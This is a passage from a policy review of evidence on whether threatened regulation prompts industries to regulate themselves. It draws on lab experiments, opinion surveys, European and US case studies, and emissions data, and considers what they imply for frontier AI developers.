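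In each round, each of the six players in a group chose how much to emit. A player earned most by emitting 20 units, so a group that ignored pollution emitted 120. For the first five rounds there was no policy, and players emitted about 20 units each. From the sixth round, the group had a target of 72 units, which it could meet most cheaply if everyone emitted 12. If the group missed the target, all six players faced a tax for the next three rounds, after which the group could try again.

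The tax cost each player 2,500 tokens for every unit the whole group emitted above a threshold. The threshold was 66 units in the mild version and 50 in the severe one. Both thresholds were below the target, so a group that missed the target and then cut to 72 would still pay. Over three rounds, each player in that group would owe 45,000 tokens (about $0.64) in the mild version and 165,000 (about $2.36) in the severe one. Cutting emissions from 20 to 12 cost a player only about 6,700 tokens a round, or ten cents.

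On the expected-cost condition, nearly everyone should volunteer. The catch is that one player's effort is wasted if the others fall short. If a player thinks the other five will do exactly their share with probability q, volunteering pays in the mild version when

q × 45,000 ≥ 6,700

which means a q of about 15%. In the severe version, 4% is enough. (Players could escape part of the severe tax by cutting below 72 once it applied, and many did, so the real threat was weaker than these figures.)

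Suter and colleagues also tried a tax whose severity depended on how far the group missed the target. Every unit above 72 lowered the threshold by one unit for the next three rounds, so players gained from cutting back even if they expected the others not to. In a final version, they kept the severe tax and let groups talk for up to five minutes before some rounds. Players could make nonbinding promises but could not threaten or pay each other. Four groups played each version.

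| Threatened tax | Could players talk? | Rounds, out of 18, in which each group met the target voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | No | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Severe | No | 0, 5, 18, 0 |
| Grows with the miss | No | 0, 0, 0, 14 |
| Severe | Yes | 18, 14, 18, 18 |

Groups that could talk almost always met the target, while most groups that could not talk never did. The only failure among the groups that could talk happened because a player typed the wrong number, for which the player apologized at the next discussion. Three tax rounds followed, which account for the rest of that group's missing rounds.

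Groups failed even though most players did their share. In the first round under threat, 58 of the 72 players in the silent groups cut back to 12 units or fewer. But if each player independently has a four-in-five chance of cutting back, all six in a group will do so only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Suter and colleagues suspect that most of the players who didn't cut back had miscalculated, because a similar share failed to do so even in a small side test where a player's own emissions alone decided whether the tax followed. Once a group had missed the target, players stopped trusting each other. Average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units in the first half of the policy rounds to 17.3 in the second under the mild threat, and from 12.9 to 14.2 under the severe threat.

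Even so, players under a threat polluted less than players with no policy, so a study that recorded only whether groups met the target would have missed most of the effect. The voluntary stage also did no measurable harm. An ordinary tax without one achieved about 82% of the possible gain to society. Under the three threats, groups that could not talk achieved between 75% and 82%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Groups that could talk achieved 98%.

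The results fit poorly with Dawson and Segerson's prediction that some firms would cut pollution while the others benefited. In the laboratory, members of groups that met the target shared the effort almost equally, while in most of the other groups cooperation broke down across the whole group. One difference from the model is that players could not see who had polluted, so a player willing to do more could not tell whose shortfall to make up.

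A few minutes of talk worked very well, which is encouraging for AI because frontier developers are few and their staff know each other, though competition law limits what rivals may agree. But the threat of a tax in the laboratory was also unusually credible. The tax automatically followed a missed target, everybody knew its size, and no player could spend tokens on lobbying against it.

### Whether voluntary action reduces demand for a law

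A company can forestall a rule only if its voluntary action persuades the people who would otherwise push for one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) with voters, activists and government officials, using six environmental issues, including bluefin tuna and plastic packaging.

The researchers first asked each participant about a strict rule, such as a ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that critics blame for killing bees. They then described a voluntary program and asked again. The program was either broad, with every company in the industry taking part, or narrow, with half taking part. It was also either shallow or deep. In the shallow insecticide program, manufacturers offered farmers free training in safe use, and in the deep one they also stopped selling to farmers whose crops attract bees.

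The supplement to Malhotra and colleagues covers two samples of activists: 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 who had signed a petition on climate change. On a scale from 0 to 100, a broad and deep program cut their support for the strict rule by 17 to 21 points, depending on the sample and on whether the issue came first, second or third. A broad but shallow program cut it by 10 to 16 points. When only half the industry joined, support changed little, ranging from a fall of three points to a rise of one.

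An industry that wants to forestall a rule could therefore get more than half the political benefit of a deep program from a cheaper, shallow one, provided that every company joined. The activists were not necessarily fooled, because a ban adds less when companies have already reduced the harm, but free training for farmers falls far short of a ban.

It is less clear how strictly the effect depends on full participation. Malhotra and colleagues wrote in their 2017 working paper that they saw it "only when nearly all companies" joined, but in the published abstract they wrote that it appeared "most strongly" when all did. The published wording fits the data better. Each activist judged both a broad and a narrow program for the same issue, and a narrow program looks worse to someone who has just imagined a broad one. Among the programs that people saw first, the narrow ones reduced support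 by one to six points.

Malhotra and colleagues report that modest programs also dissuaded voters and officials. The voter sample was 1,708 American adults. The officials came from two surveys, each sent to more than 10,000 people, which drew 923 and 608 responses. About three-quarters or more of these officials worked in local government, so the result applies more to mayors and council members than to the legislators who write AI laws.

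Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, seem to have found the opposite. In two studies, they examined how public support for a law changes after companies announce that they have adopted a contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs. Announcements could increase support for legislation, with effects that differed by political orientation. Dana and Nadler had reasoned beforehand that a company's action may prompt people to recognize a problem that needs regulation.

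Much of the conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. Malhotra and colleagues asked whether people still wanted a rule far stricter than anything the industry had volunteered. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice itself, and a company that already sells cage-free eggs is evidence that such a law is workable. The studies also differed in how many companies had acted. When only one company has announced a change, a law would bring the rest of the industry into line, but that argument no longer applies once every company has joined.

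This explains how both results could be right, but not how large either effect is. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two further preregistered experiments with over 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and then asked about laws requiring a deposit on bottles. The pledges made no significant difference to support for the laws. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola but did not make the company any better at persuading people for or against the law.

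In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues returned to insecticides, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest fall in support, and tried to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They described real efforts by the retailer Walmart and backing from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about three points out of 100 when they compared separate groups, and by about five when they compared the same people before and after. Participants who read about Walmart were more inclined to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support for one.

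Kim and colleagues then repeated the whole-industry test from the earlier work and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the description, support fell by less than two points. These results seriously weaken the claim that ordinary voters are easy to satisfy with voluntary programs. They don't undermine the activist results, because Kim and colleagues surveyed the general public, and people who follow an issue closely may respond differently.

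*Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023) reports an experiment with 2,051 people around a Swiss national referendum on a climate law. The opportunity to invest in a climate-conscious fund did not reduce their support for climate regulation either, though they seemed to overestimate what the fund would achieve. Investing one's own money differs from hearing a company's promise, but both raise the worry that a private remedy makes a public one seem unnecessary.

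If voters barely respond, a company that wants to forestall a law has to persuade a smaller audience, such as legislators and regulators or, as the activist results suggest, activists. Egorov and Harstad's model of activist pressure also depends more on these groups than on public opinion.

### Public views of self-regulation in AI

Recent experiments on AI have measured which kind of regulation people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed participants pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The survey combined these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's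 choices.

People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for government over company authority was about a quarter as large. Participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, those in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly favored self-regulation by companies. For AI in the workplace, the pooled sample had no clear preference either.

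Opposition to self-regulation looks much stronger in American polls that ask about the choice directly. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and offering only those two options encourages firm answers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people had to weigh who regulates against the purpose of the regulation, and the purpose mattered more to them. A company that convinced the public it was putting safety first might therefore overcome much of the preference for government control.

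The public would first have to believe such a promise. In another poll that month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9.1% of 1,690 American adults thought AI companies had designed their proposals for regulation mainly to protect the public. Malhotra and colleagues asked people to suppose that companies had actually taken the voluntary steps, so their results would overstate the effect of promises that the public doubts.

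An experimenter could use AI companies' existing pledges to test whether such promises weaken support for a law. The White House's 2023 voluntary commitments attracted 16 companies, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), so they are closer to the whole-industry program in Malhotra and colleagues' study than to a single company's announcement. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test the effect of pledges, since they varied who would regulate AI but not whether companies had already promised anything.

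### From participants to frontier developers

Random assignment shows that the texts changed what managers said they would do, and that the threatened tax changed what players did when money was at stake. But a hospital manager or a Cornell student is not much like an AI company. A developer's executives, lawyers, researchers and investors want different things and take months to settle on a response to a coming rule, and the sums are many millions of times larger than the ten cents a player saved by polluting.

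Unlike frontier developers, the participants also couldn't try to change the rules they faced. Managers couldn't ask for amendments to the Algorithmic Accountability Act before filling in their budgets, and players couldn't get the target raised from 72 to 90. The experiments therefore cannot show how a company divides its effort between preparing for a rule and trying to change it.

A more realistic experiment would have to announce a future law for a randomly chosen group of frontier developers and exempt the rest. No legislature is likely to agree to that, and there are too few frontier developers for random selection to even out the differences between them.

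## Case studies of industries that promised to regulate themselves

In the laboratory, a tax followed automatically when players missed their target. A real government that accepts an industry's promise has to check on it for years and, if the industry fails, start making a law from scratch. Case studies can follow the government and the industry through that period and show what happened to the promise. They cannot prove that a threat caused the promise, because they have no comparison group.

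### Paper and PVC

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied the European paper and PVC industries, which both made environmental promises around 2000. PVC is a plastic common in pipes and window frames.

PVC manufacturers used lead and cadmium compounds to stabilize the plastic, and recyclers took back very little of it. In March 2000 the industry issued a voluntary commitment. That July the European Commission published a consultation paper on PVC that included mandatory measures among its options, and the next year the industry strengthened its commitment under the name Vinyl 2010. The industry promised to stop using cadmium stabilizers, phase out lead ones by 2015 and recycle 200,000 tonnes of PVC waste a year by 2010. A committee that included Commission officials and members of the European Parliament reviewed its annual reports.

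The paper industry faced the threat of European rules on recycling. In November 2000 it promised that Europe would recycle 56% of its paper by 2005. Waste Management World's *Commitment to 70% Recycling Rate by EU Paper Industry* calls this declaration the industry's own initiative and reports that the industry set up a council to monitor progress. The Commission had a smaller role than in the PVC case. A later version of the promise, the *European Declaration on Paper Recycling* (2017), lists the Commission as a "permanent observer".

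Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation prompted both industries to regulate themselves. But once the promises had averted legislation, the industries carried them out under only a weak threat. This is to be expected, because officials who have accepted a promise move on to other problems. To revive the threat, they would need evidence of failure, and the industry itself collects much of that evidence.

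With so little pressure from government, the industries' results depended on whether the promised measures were profitable. Héritier and Eckert attribute the two sectors' different performance to market incentives. Paper mills buy used paper as a raw material, so recycling more of it often saves them money. PVC waste is scattered through old buildings and mixed with other materials, and new PVC is cheap, so recycling PVC mostly added costs.

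The later figures complicate this account a little. Ringman-Beck's *Paper Recycling* gives a European recycling rate of 68.9% for 2010, above the industry's second target of 66%, and the industry then promised 70%. This fits the market-incentive explanation. But the PVC industry also beat its target, increasing the amount recycled under its program from less than 40,000 tonnes in 2005 to about 260,000 tonnes in 2010. A public target and deadline may have kept some pressure on the industry after the legal threat had faded. The target was also modest, since Europeans were throwing away several million tonnes of PVC a year.

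The formal models predict that firms which acted only to prevent a rule will relax whatever measures they can once the threat of regulation has passed. Neither industry obviously did so. The paper industry's behavior is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the mills had a reason to recycle even without that threat.

### A threat that broke up an agreement

Héritier and Eckert assume that companies want to avoid legislation. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes an industry in which some companies wanted the threatened law and others wanted to stop it. The study draws on interviews with 18 people involved in setting standards for freight containers in Europe.

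The standard international container carries European pallets inefficiently, so European hauliers, railways and shipping companies had developed many incompatible containers. In the mid-1990s a group of companies that combined road and rail transport began to write a common standard in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had agreed on the basic design of a container that cranes could lift and stack and that would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international one.

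In 2003 the Commission tried to help by proposing to recognize the design as an official European standard. Companies would still be free to ignore the standard, but the Commission implied that it would bring in further legislation if they did. It refused to say what that legislation would contain, and rumors spread of tax incentives, subsidies reserved for companies that used the new container, and a ban on other containers after a few years. Companies took the threat seriously, partly because the Commission's transport department was known for imposing laws on the industry.

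The agreement then lost its majority, so CEN never called a vote. Road hauliers and shipping operators that had ignored the committee now joined it because the standard might become compulsory, and they wanted to change the design or block it. Barge owners argued that the new containers were so wide that only three would fit side by side instead of four, which would cut their capacity by a quarter.

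The Commission's proposal also needed the consent of the Council, which represents national governments, and of the European Parliament. Hauliers and deep-sea shippers persuaded the Council to drop the proposal after one round of discussion. Parliament supported it at first, but the shippers had the proposed container narrowed to fit their vessels, which made it unsuitable for pallets. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2008. Meanwhile, it had reinterpreted existing vehicle size limits to permit a 45-foot container that the shipping industry had long wanted, so the rules were looser than before the proposal.

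Meyer argues that self-regulation works best in a small group whose members have compatible goals. Most companies stay away because taking part costs money and the result may never affect them. A threat to make the result binding removes the second reason and brings in companies with different interests. It also gives opponents new venues, such as a legislature that can reject what a technical committee would have approved. The journal version, *Political contestation of self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy* (Meyer, 2013), describes this as a change in both the forum that decides an issue and the way people understand it, in this case from an engineering problem to a dispute over who would pay.

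It is less certain that the standard would have succeeded without the threat. Companies outside the committee did not adopt the design in the six years between the preliminary agreement and the Commission's proposal. They had real objections, and would probably have raised them or kept their old containers whenever someone asked them to switch.

The Commission's threat was also unusual. It told the transport companies that they might all have to use a design written by some of their competitors, whereas PVC makers could choose how to reduce the harm from their product. Companies that may be forced to adopt a rival's method have a reason to fight it, and the same could happen in AI if a government threatened to make one developer's safety framework compulsory for the rest.

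### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 ACEA, the association of European carmakers, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars its members sold in the European Union to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, from about 186 in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission said it would propose legislation if the industry failed, and it published joint monitoring reports with the carmakers' associations.

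The agreement looked good on paper because it had a numerical target, a deadline, a stated threat of legislation and only about a dozen European companies to monitor. The carmakers met their interim target for 2003, but progress then slowed, and new cars in the EU still averaged about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008.

The agreement set a target for the whole association and did not divide it among the members. A maker of large cars could therefore leave the effort to makers of small ones, the free-riding that Dawson and Segerson modeled. Carmakers also had a commercial reason to miss their target, unlike the paper mills, which had one to exceed their promise. Buyers wanted heavier and more powerful cars, and carmakers earned more by selling them.

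Monitoring worked in this case, because the annual figures showed by the middle of the decade that the industry would fall short. The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would legislate and proposed a law that December. The 2009 regulation set a fleet average of 130 grams, gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars, and charged a penalty for every gram over. It applied to part of each fleet from 2012 and to all of it from 2015. The agreement therefore delayed binding limits for more than a decade, although monitoring under it also provided the evidence that justified them.

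Average emissions from new cars fell faster once a law was coming. They dropped by a little over two grams a year between 1995 and 2007, then by five to six grams a year from 2007 to 2011, to about 136, before any of the new limits applied. Some of this was surely anticipatory compliance, since carmakers need years to redesign their models and could not have waited until 2012. But fuel prices also rose sharply in 2008, a recession pushed buyers toward smaller cars, and several governments paid people to scrap old vehicles or taxed new ones by their emissions. Any of these would have lowered the average without a European law.

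The official numbers also overstate the improvement in both periods, because they come from a laboratory test and carmakers became better at doing well in it. New cars emitted roughly 10% more on the road than in the test around 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. A good part of the improvement, under both the promise and the law, occurred only in the test results.

### The disinformation code

The EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation is closer to AI policy because it covered large technology companies and its subject is hard to measure. That April, the Commission asked online platforms to write a code against false and misleading content, and warned that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. American legislators were making similar threats. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) quotes Senator Dianne Feinstein telling the platforms in 2017 to "do something about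 it, or we will".

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising trade associations signed the code that autumn. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. Signatories reported on their own progress toward commitments that included labeling political advertising, closing fake accounts and cutting advertising revenue for sites that spread disinformation.

Before anyone signed the code, a panel of media organizations, researchers and fact-checkers convened by the Commission objected that nobody could monitor it because it had no measurable objectives. In its 2020 assessment, the Commission reached much the same conclusion. Companies reported what they had removed or labeled, but they used different definitions, and outsiders lacked the data to check the reports or to judge whether users saw less disinformation.

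By then the Commission was preparing the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In June 2022, with the law nearly complete, 34 signatories adopted a stronger code with 44 commitments and a common reporting system. The approaching law seems to have led within months to stronger commitments than four years of a vaguer threat had, though the Commission had also written detailed guidance for the new code.

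Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022, left the code in May 2023, three months before the law's duties began for the largest platforms. It still had to obey the law, but it was no longer bound by promises that regulators might have used to judge its compliance.

In 2025 the Commission made the code part of the Digital Services Act's system. Signing stayed voluntary, but the independent auditors whom the largest platforms must hire would now check whether signatories kept their commitments. That January, before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube and would withdraw from the code's commitments on the subject. SB 53 later gave AI developers a similar incentive to cut back their promises early. (Google also argued that fact-checking did not suit its services, and Meta ended its American fact-checking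 program the same month, when the political mood in Washington had changed.)

### Threats as a tool of government

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) uses ten case studies to argue that legislators often change behavior by threatening a law they never pass. Companies know more about their business than legislators do, so a threat can lead them to find a cheaper or better solution than a statute would have prescribed. They can also revise that solution faster than legislators can amend a statute when circumstances change.

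Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, made a narrower case for threats by regulatory agencies. Wu argued that they are most useful when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, as with a new technology, and much harder to justify in settled industries. A formal rule written while the industry is still changing may rest on bad guesses and last for decades. If the agency does nothing, the industry settles its habits and business models without anyone representing the public.

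Wu's main example dates from 2004, when Michael Powell, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told broadband companies in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of their users. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. According to *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014), the company settled in less than a month and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or that the FCC had authority over the matter. A court later held that the FCC had no power to enforce such principles against another company, Comcast.

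Brito sees this as a reason to reject threats. An agency that lacks facts can investigate without telling anyone how to behave in the meantime. Companies are also not really free to ignore a threat, since a threat that nobody feared would be useless. If companies obey, the regulator's mistakes do real harm, and mistakes are both more likely and more harmful in the fast-moving industries where Wu recommends threats. Brito adds that without a defined problem to solve, a regulator can judge a threat's success only by whether the company obeyed.

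Halfteck set out the advantages of legislative threats but shares much of this concern. A legislator who gets results by threat doesn't need a majority, avoids a possible presidential veto and leaves no statute for a court to review. Halfteck concluded that in the long run these drawbacks always outweigh the benefits, and recommended an enacted law instead, one that aims at outcomes, takes effect after a delay and expires under stated conditions. The delay would still give companies notice, but legislators would have to vote first.

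Álvarez Ugarte gives an example of such evasion from the United States. Two bills against online piracy, SOPA and PIPA, failed in Congress, but large internet companies later adopted some of the bills' provisions voluntarily, under informal pressure. Users who had helped defeat the bills had no vote on these agreements.

Much of this pressure is also hidden from the public. Álvarez Ugarte counted 92 events from 2021 in a court's account of how US officials pressed social media companies over false claims, many of them about Covid-19. Of these events, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, so an outsider following the public statements would have missed most of the contact between the officials and the companies. The count is only a rough guide, because the Supreme Court later found the record in that case inadequate. Álvarez Ugarte proposes requiring officials to record and regularly disclose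 these communications, though they could still make threats.

Threats of regulation can also lose force over time. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) compares the FCC with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which relied on informal threats when computerized medical devices appeared in the 1980s. The FDA never followed them with binding rules suited to the technology, and its early position became a weak default that lasted through a revolution in computing. The FCC turned its internet principles into binding regulations within a few years. Cortez concludes that an agency should use threats only as a short step toward binding action. Héritier and Eckert had found the same loss of force from the industry's side, since officials have a reason to stop once a threat has produced a promise.

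### Conditions that recur

| Promise | Measurable target | Commercial interest in keeping it | Threat after the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | Strong | Weak | Beat its 2010 target |
| PVC | Yes | Weak | Weak | Slow start, then beat its 2010 target |
| Containers | A single design | Strong for some, negative for others | Strong, until Council and Parliament objected | No standard, looser rules |
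| Cars | Yes | Weak or negative | Weak until about 2007 | Missed, then a binding law |
| Disinformation | No | Mixed | Grew from 2020 | Stronger code, then a law and some withdrawals |

The carmakers missed their target, but because it was clear, everyone could see the failure, and the Commission could then renew its threat with evidence. The platforms' promises were so vague that officials spent two years working out whether the companies had kept them. Self-monitoring was enough for the paper industry, where mills could gain little by exaggerating, but it would be less suitable for promises that cost money to keep.

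Companies reach an agreement more easily when there are few of them, and Meyer's case suggests that similar interests help more. Neither condition ensures that the companies carry the agreement out. About a dozen carmakers could easily watch each other, but no one was responsible for the shared total until the law gave each company its own target. Frontier developers are also few, but their business models differ, so a rule that is easy for one to follow can be hard for another.

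The threat of regulation also has to continue after an industry makes its promise. The carmakers and the platforms both did more when legislators returned with an actual bill. In a doctoral thesis on platform regulation, Neudert goes further, concluding that the state keeps its regulatory power only where clear rules exist and it can enforce them. The paper industry is a partial exception, since it kept improving without much of a threat, but its improvements were also profitable. By the same reasoning, if the threat fades, AI developers should be more likely to keep doing tests that also improve the product than tests that only delay a release.

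These conditions are drawn from a few cases that scholars did not choose at random. Héritier and Eckert studied industries that had made promises, which leaves out any industry that was threatened and did nothing. Halfteck chose cases to show that threats work, and Meyer's case is interesting because the threat failed. The agreements on cars and disinformation are well known partly because laws followed them, whereas a promise that solved its problem would attract less attention. Threats made in private are mostly missing. The cases can therefore show how a promise succeeds or fails, but not how often either happens. Almost all of the promises were also European, made to a Commission that can propose laws but cannot pass them alone, and companies may respond differently to a government that can carry out its threat alone.

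## Measured behavior before environmental rules took effect

Environmental agencies have recorded thousands of companies' emissions for many years, and governments count nearly every truck and car sold. Economists have used these records to measure what companies did before a rule applied, where possible by comparing them with companies that faced a weaker threat of regulation. These comparisons are less reliable than an experiment, because nobody assigned the threat at random. But the companies were spending their own money, and some had years to decide how to respond.

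Some companies cut pollution before any law limited it, while others rushed to do what the coming law would make expensive.

### Toxic chemicals and the strength of the threat

A 1986 law required American manufacturers to report their releases of more than 400 toxic chemicals, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues used these figures to test the main prediction of their model, that firms do more voluntarily when the threat of a law grows. In a 1998 version of their paper, they followed 17 of the chemicals in each state from 1987 to 1992. Total releases of the 17 fell by 40% over that period.

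One study measured the threat of regulation by the share of a state's residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members of these environmental groups want less pollution and are already organized, so they can campaign for a law more easily. The outcome was the quantity of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries, so a state did not look clean just because it had few factories. States with proportionally more members had significantly lower releases per dollar.

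Causation could also run the other way, because environmentalists may choose to live in clean states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore predicted each state's membership in environmental groups from other traits, such as education and the Republican share of the 1988 vote, and used the prediction in place of the actual figure. This removes the problem only if those traits affect pollution solely through the threat of regulation, which is doubtful. A state with many educated, Democratic voters may also enforce its existing laws more strictly, and its residents may be quicker to sue or boycott a polluter.

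Publishing the figures may also have reduced pollution by itself. Maxwell and colleagues cite one study in which companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out, and another in which the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than their industry peers. Those companies may have been as worried about their investors' reactions as about new laws.

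US law was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damage the ozone layer. Companies that gave these two up early were preparing for a rule they could not stop. Maxwell and colleagues were therefore not quite right when they wrote that no rule covered the 17 chemicals and that government regulation could not explain the fall.

### Climate reporting before a rule that never applied

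In June 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The agency issued the final rule in August 2015, but the Supreme Court suspended it six months later and it never took effect. Companies that changed their behavior because of the plan were therefore responding only to the prospect of regulation.

Hsueh (2019), in *Online Appendix for 'Voluntary Climate Action and Credible Regulatory Threat'*, compared how fully American and foreign companies among the world's 500 largest reported on their emissions and climate policies to the Carbon Disclosure Project from 2011 to 2015. The project is a nonprofit that scores these reports out of 100. The two groups had about the same average score until 2013, but the American scores rose more sharply in 2014.

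Companies that already employed a senior manager for climate change responded most. Hsueh reports in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* that American companies with such a manager became about twice as likely to take part. Among companies that reported, those with a manager scored about 14 points higher after the proposal than those without one. This makes sense because a company with a climate department can fill in a longer questionnaire with little extra work.

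Including foreign companies makes this a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison, but most of the American companies did not run power plants, so the plan itself posed little threat to them. They may have expected further climate rules, or responded to something else that happened in the United States in 2014.

The threat of regulation had its clearest effect on what companies published, not on what they emitted. Hsueh's follow-up, *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022), examined large American companies under the same threat. Total emissions rose among companies that had adopted carbon management practices but not more advanced steps, such as having outsiders verify their figures. In consumer industries, companies reported at high levels regardless of their emissions, which Hsueh calls "cheap talk". In industries with heavy emissions,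 the companies that reported were often already efficient and were advertising this to regulators. By one measure, companies that reported did emit less for their size, so not all the disclosures were empty.

By 2019, US power plants had cut their emissions by more than the Clean Power Plan required for 2030, largely because natural gas and renewable power had become cheap. A researcher who looked only at the plan and the emissions could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the threat of regulation caused most of the drop.

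### Programs that companies joined under threat

In February 1991 the EPA invited companies to join its 33/50 program and cut their combined releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Participants received good publicity and some technical help, and companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or missing the goals. But companies may have taken the program as a sign that federal rules on these chemicals were coming.

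Early results from the 33/50 program looked impressive. Maxwell and colleagues report that releases of the 17 chemicals fell 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for all other reported chemicals. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that joining significantly reduced chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993, even after they accounted for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They also found that companies joined partly to avoid the cost of complying with mandatory rules.

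Later work was less favorable. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to give up anyway, and the program no longer appeared to have reduced the chemical industry's emissions. The 1988 baseline also made the program look more effective than it was, because cuts companies made before the program existed counted toward its goals.

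Vidovic and Khanna (2011) followed individual factories and used only data on releases that the law required the factories to report. They avoided voluntary reports because earlier research on greenhouse gases had shown that companies overstate their reductions to the government. In a 2007 paper, they had attributed the fall in participants' releases to a trend independent of the program.

Even a real reduction would not prove that companies feared a law. Sam and Innes (2004) list other reasons for volunteering, such as attracting customers who will pay more for clean products.

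Electric utilities set up a similar program, Climate Challenge, with the US Department of Energy to forestall climate legislation. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared participants with other utilities between 1995 and 2000. Overall, the two groups' emissions cuts did not differ significantly. But utilities that joined early cut their emissions more than nonparticipants did, while those that joined late did not.

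The utilities that joined Climate Challenge early faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators, had closer ties to the trade association and were more visible to the public. Those that joined late had invested much less in environmental improvements. Once enough companies have joined a program, a latecomer can benefit from its reputation by signing, and Climate Challenge had no way to punish a utility that signed and did nothing.

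The early joiners had also been making environmental efforts before they joined, so some of their lead may reflect what they would have done anyway. The finding doesn't show that joining early made a utility cleaner. It is more useful as a warning that counting signatures, like counting published documents, overstates the change in practice.

### Buying before the date

In 2001 the EPA adopted standards that cut the permitted soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy truck engines by about 90%, starting with 2007 models. The agency expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a truck that could cost more than $100,000, plus $4,600 in running costs over its life. Industry analysts and manufacturers expected price increases of $7,000 to $10,000. The rule did not apply to trucks already on the road, so a company could avoid these costs by buying an earlier model.

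Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, analyzed monthly American truck sales from 1991 to 2015, which averaged about 14,400. They predicted each month's sales from the size of the economy, the oil price, the season and the year, then looked for months when actual sales differed. In the seven months before the date they used for the standards, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted. In the seven months after it, they bought about 5,230 fewer. In total, companies bought about 31,000 more trucks than predicted before the date and 37,000 fewer after it, and the difference between these totals is small enough to be chance. Companies seem mainly to have bought trucks earlier than they otherwise would have.

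The size of the surge is very uncertain because the estimate depends on the window used. Shortening the window from seven months to five lowers the estimate to about 2,250 extra trucks a month, while shortening it to six raises it to nearly 7,400. Oil prices also rose by two-thirds in 2007, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the standards from that of fuel prices.

The start date is also a problem. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins use July 2007, but FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) told truck buyers to expect the new standards in January 2007. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *2007 Truck Market* (2007), production had soared in 2006 as buyers tried to beat the new rules, and dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. Sales from that stock may explain why the first half of 2007 still looked strong. The statistical model also gives each calendar year its own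 average, so it would mostly miss a boom that lasted through 2006.

Other estimates vary widely. Analysts quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking put the early purchases at about 55,000 trucks, many of them bought by large fleets. NADA, the American dealers' association, cites a survey that found about 104,000 extra trucks in 2005 and 2006 and 149,000 fewer in the next two years, though a recession had begun by the end of 2007. Dealers and manufacturers have an interest in high figures, which they use to argue against new standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disputes the industry's claims in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* and points out that the industry's estimates disagree with each other.

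A commissioned analysis by the consultancy ERM (2022) examined four sets of engine standards between 2004 and 2014, using cars and light trucks as a comparison group. It found no effect on manufacturing jobs, and its results for sales and production generally did not support early buying, though some effects were significant. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected the same comparison because fuel prices and economic growth affect family cars and freight trucks differently. They also rejected Canada as a comparison because it adopted the same standards at the same time.

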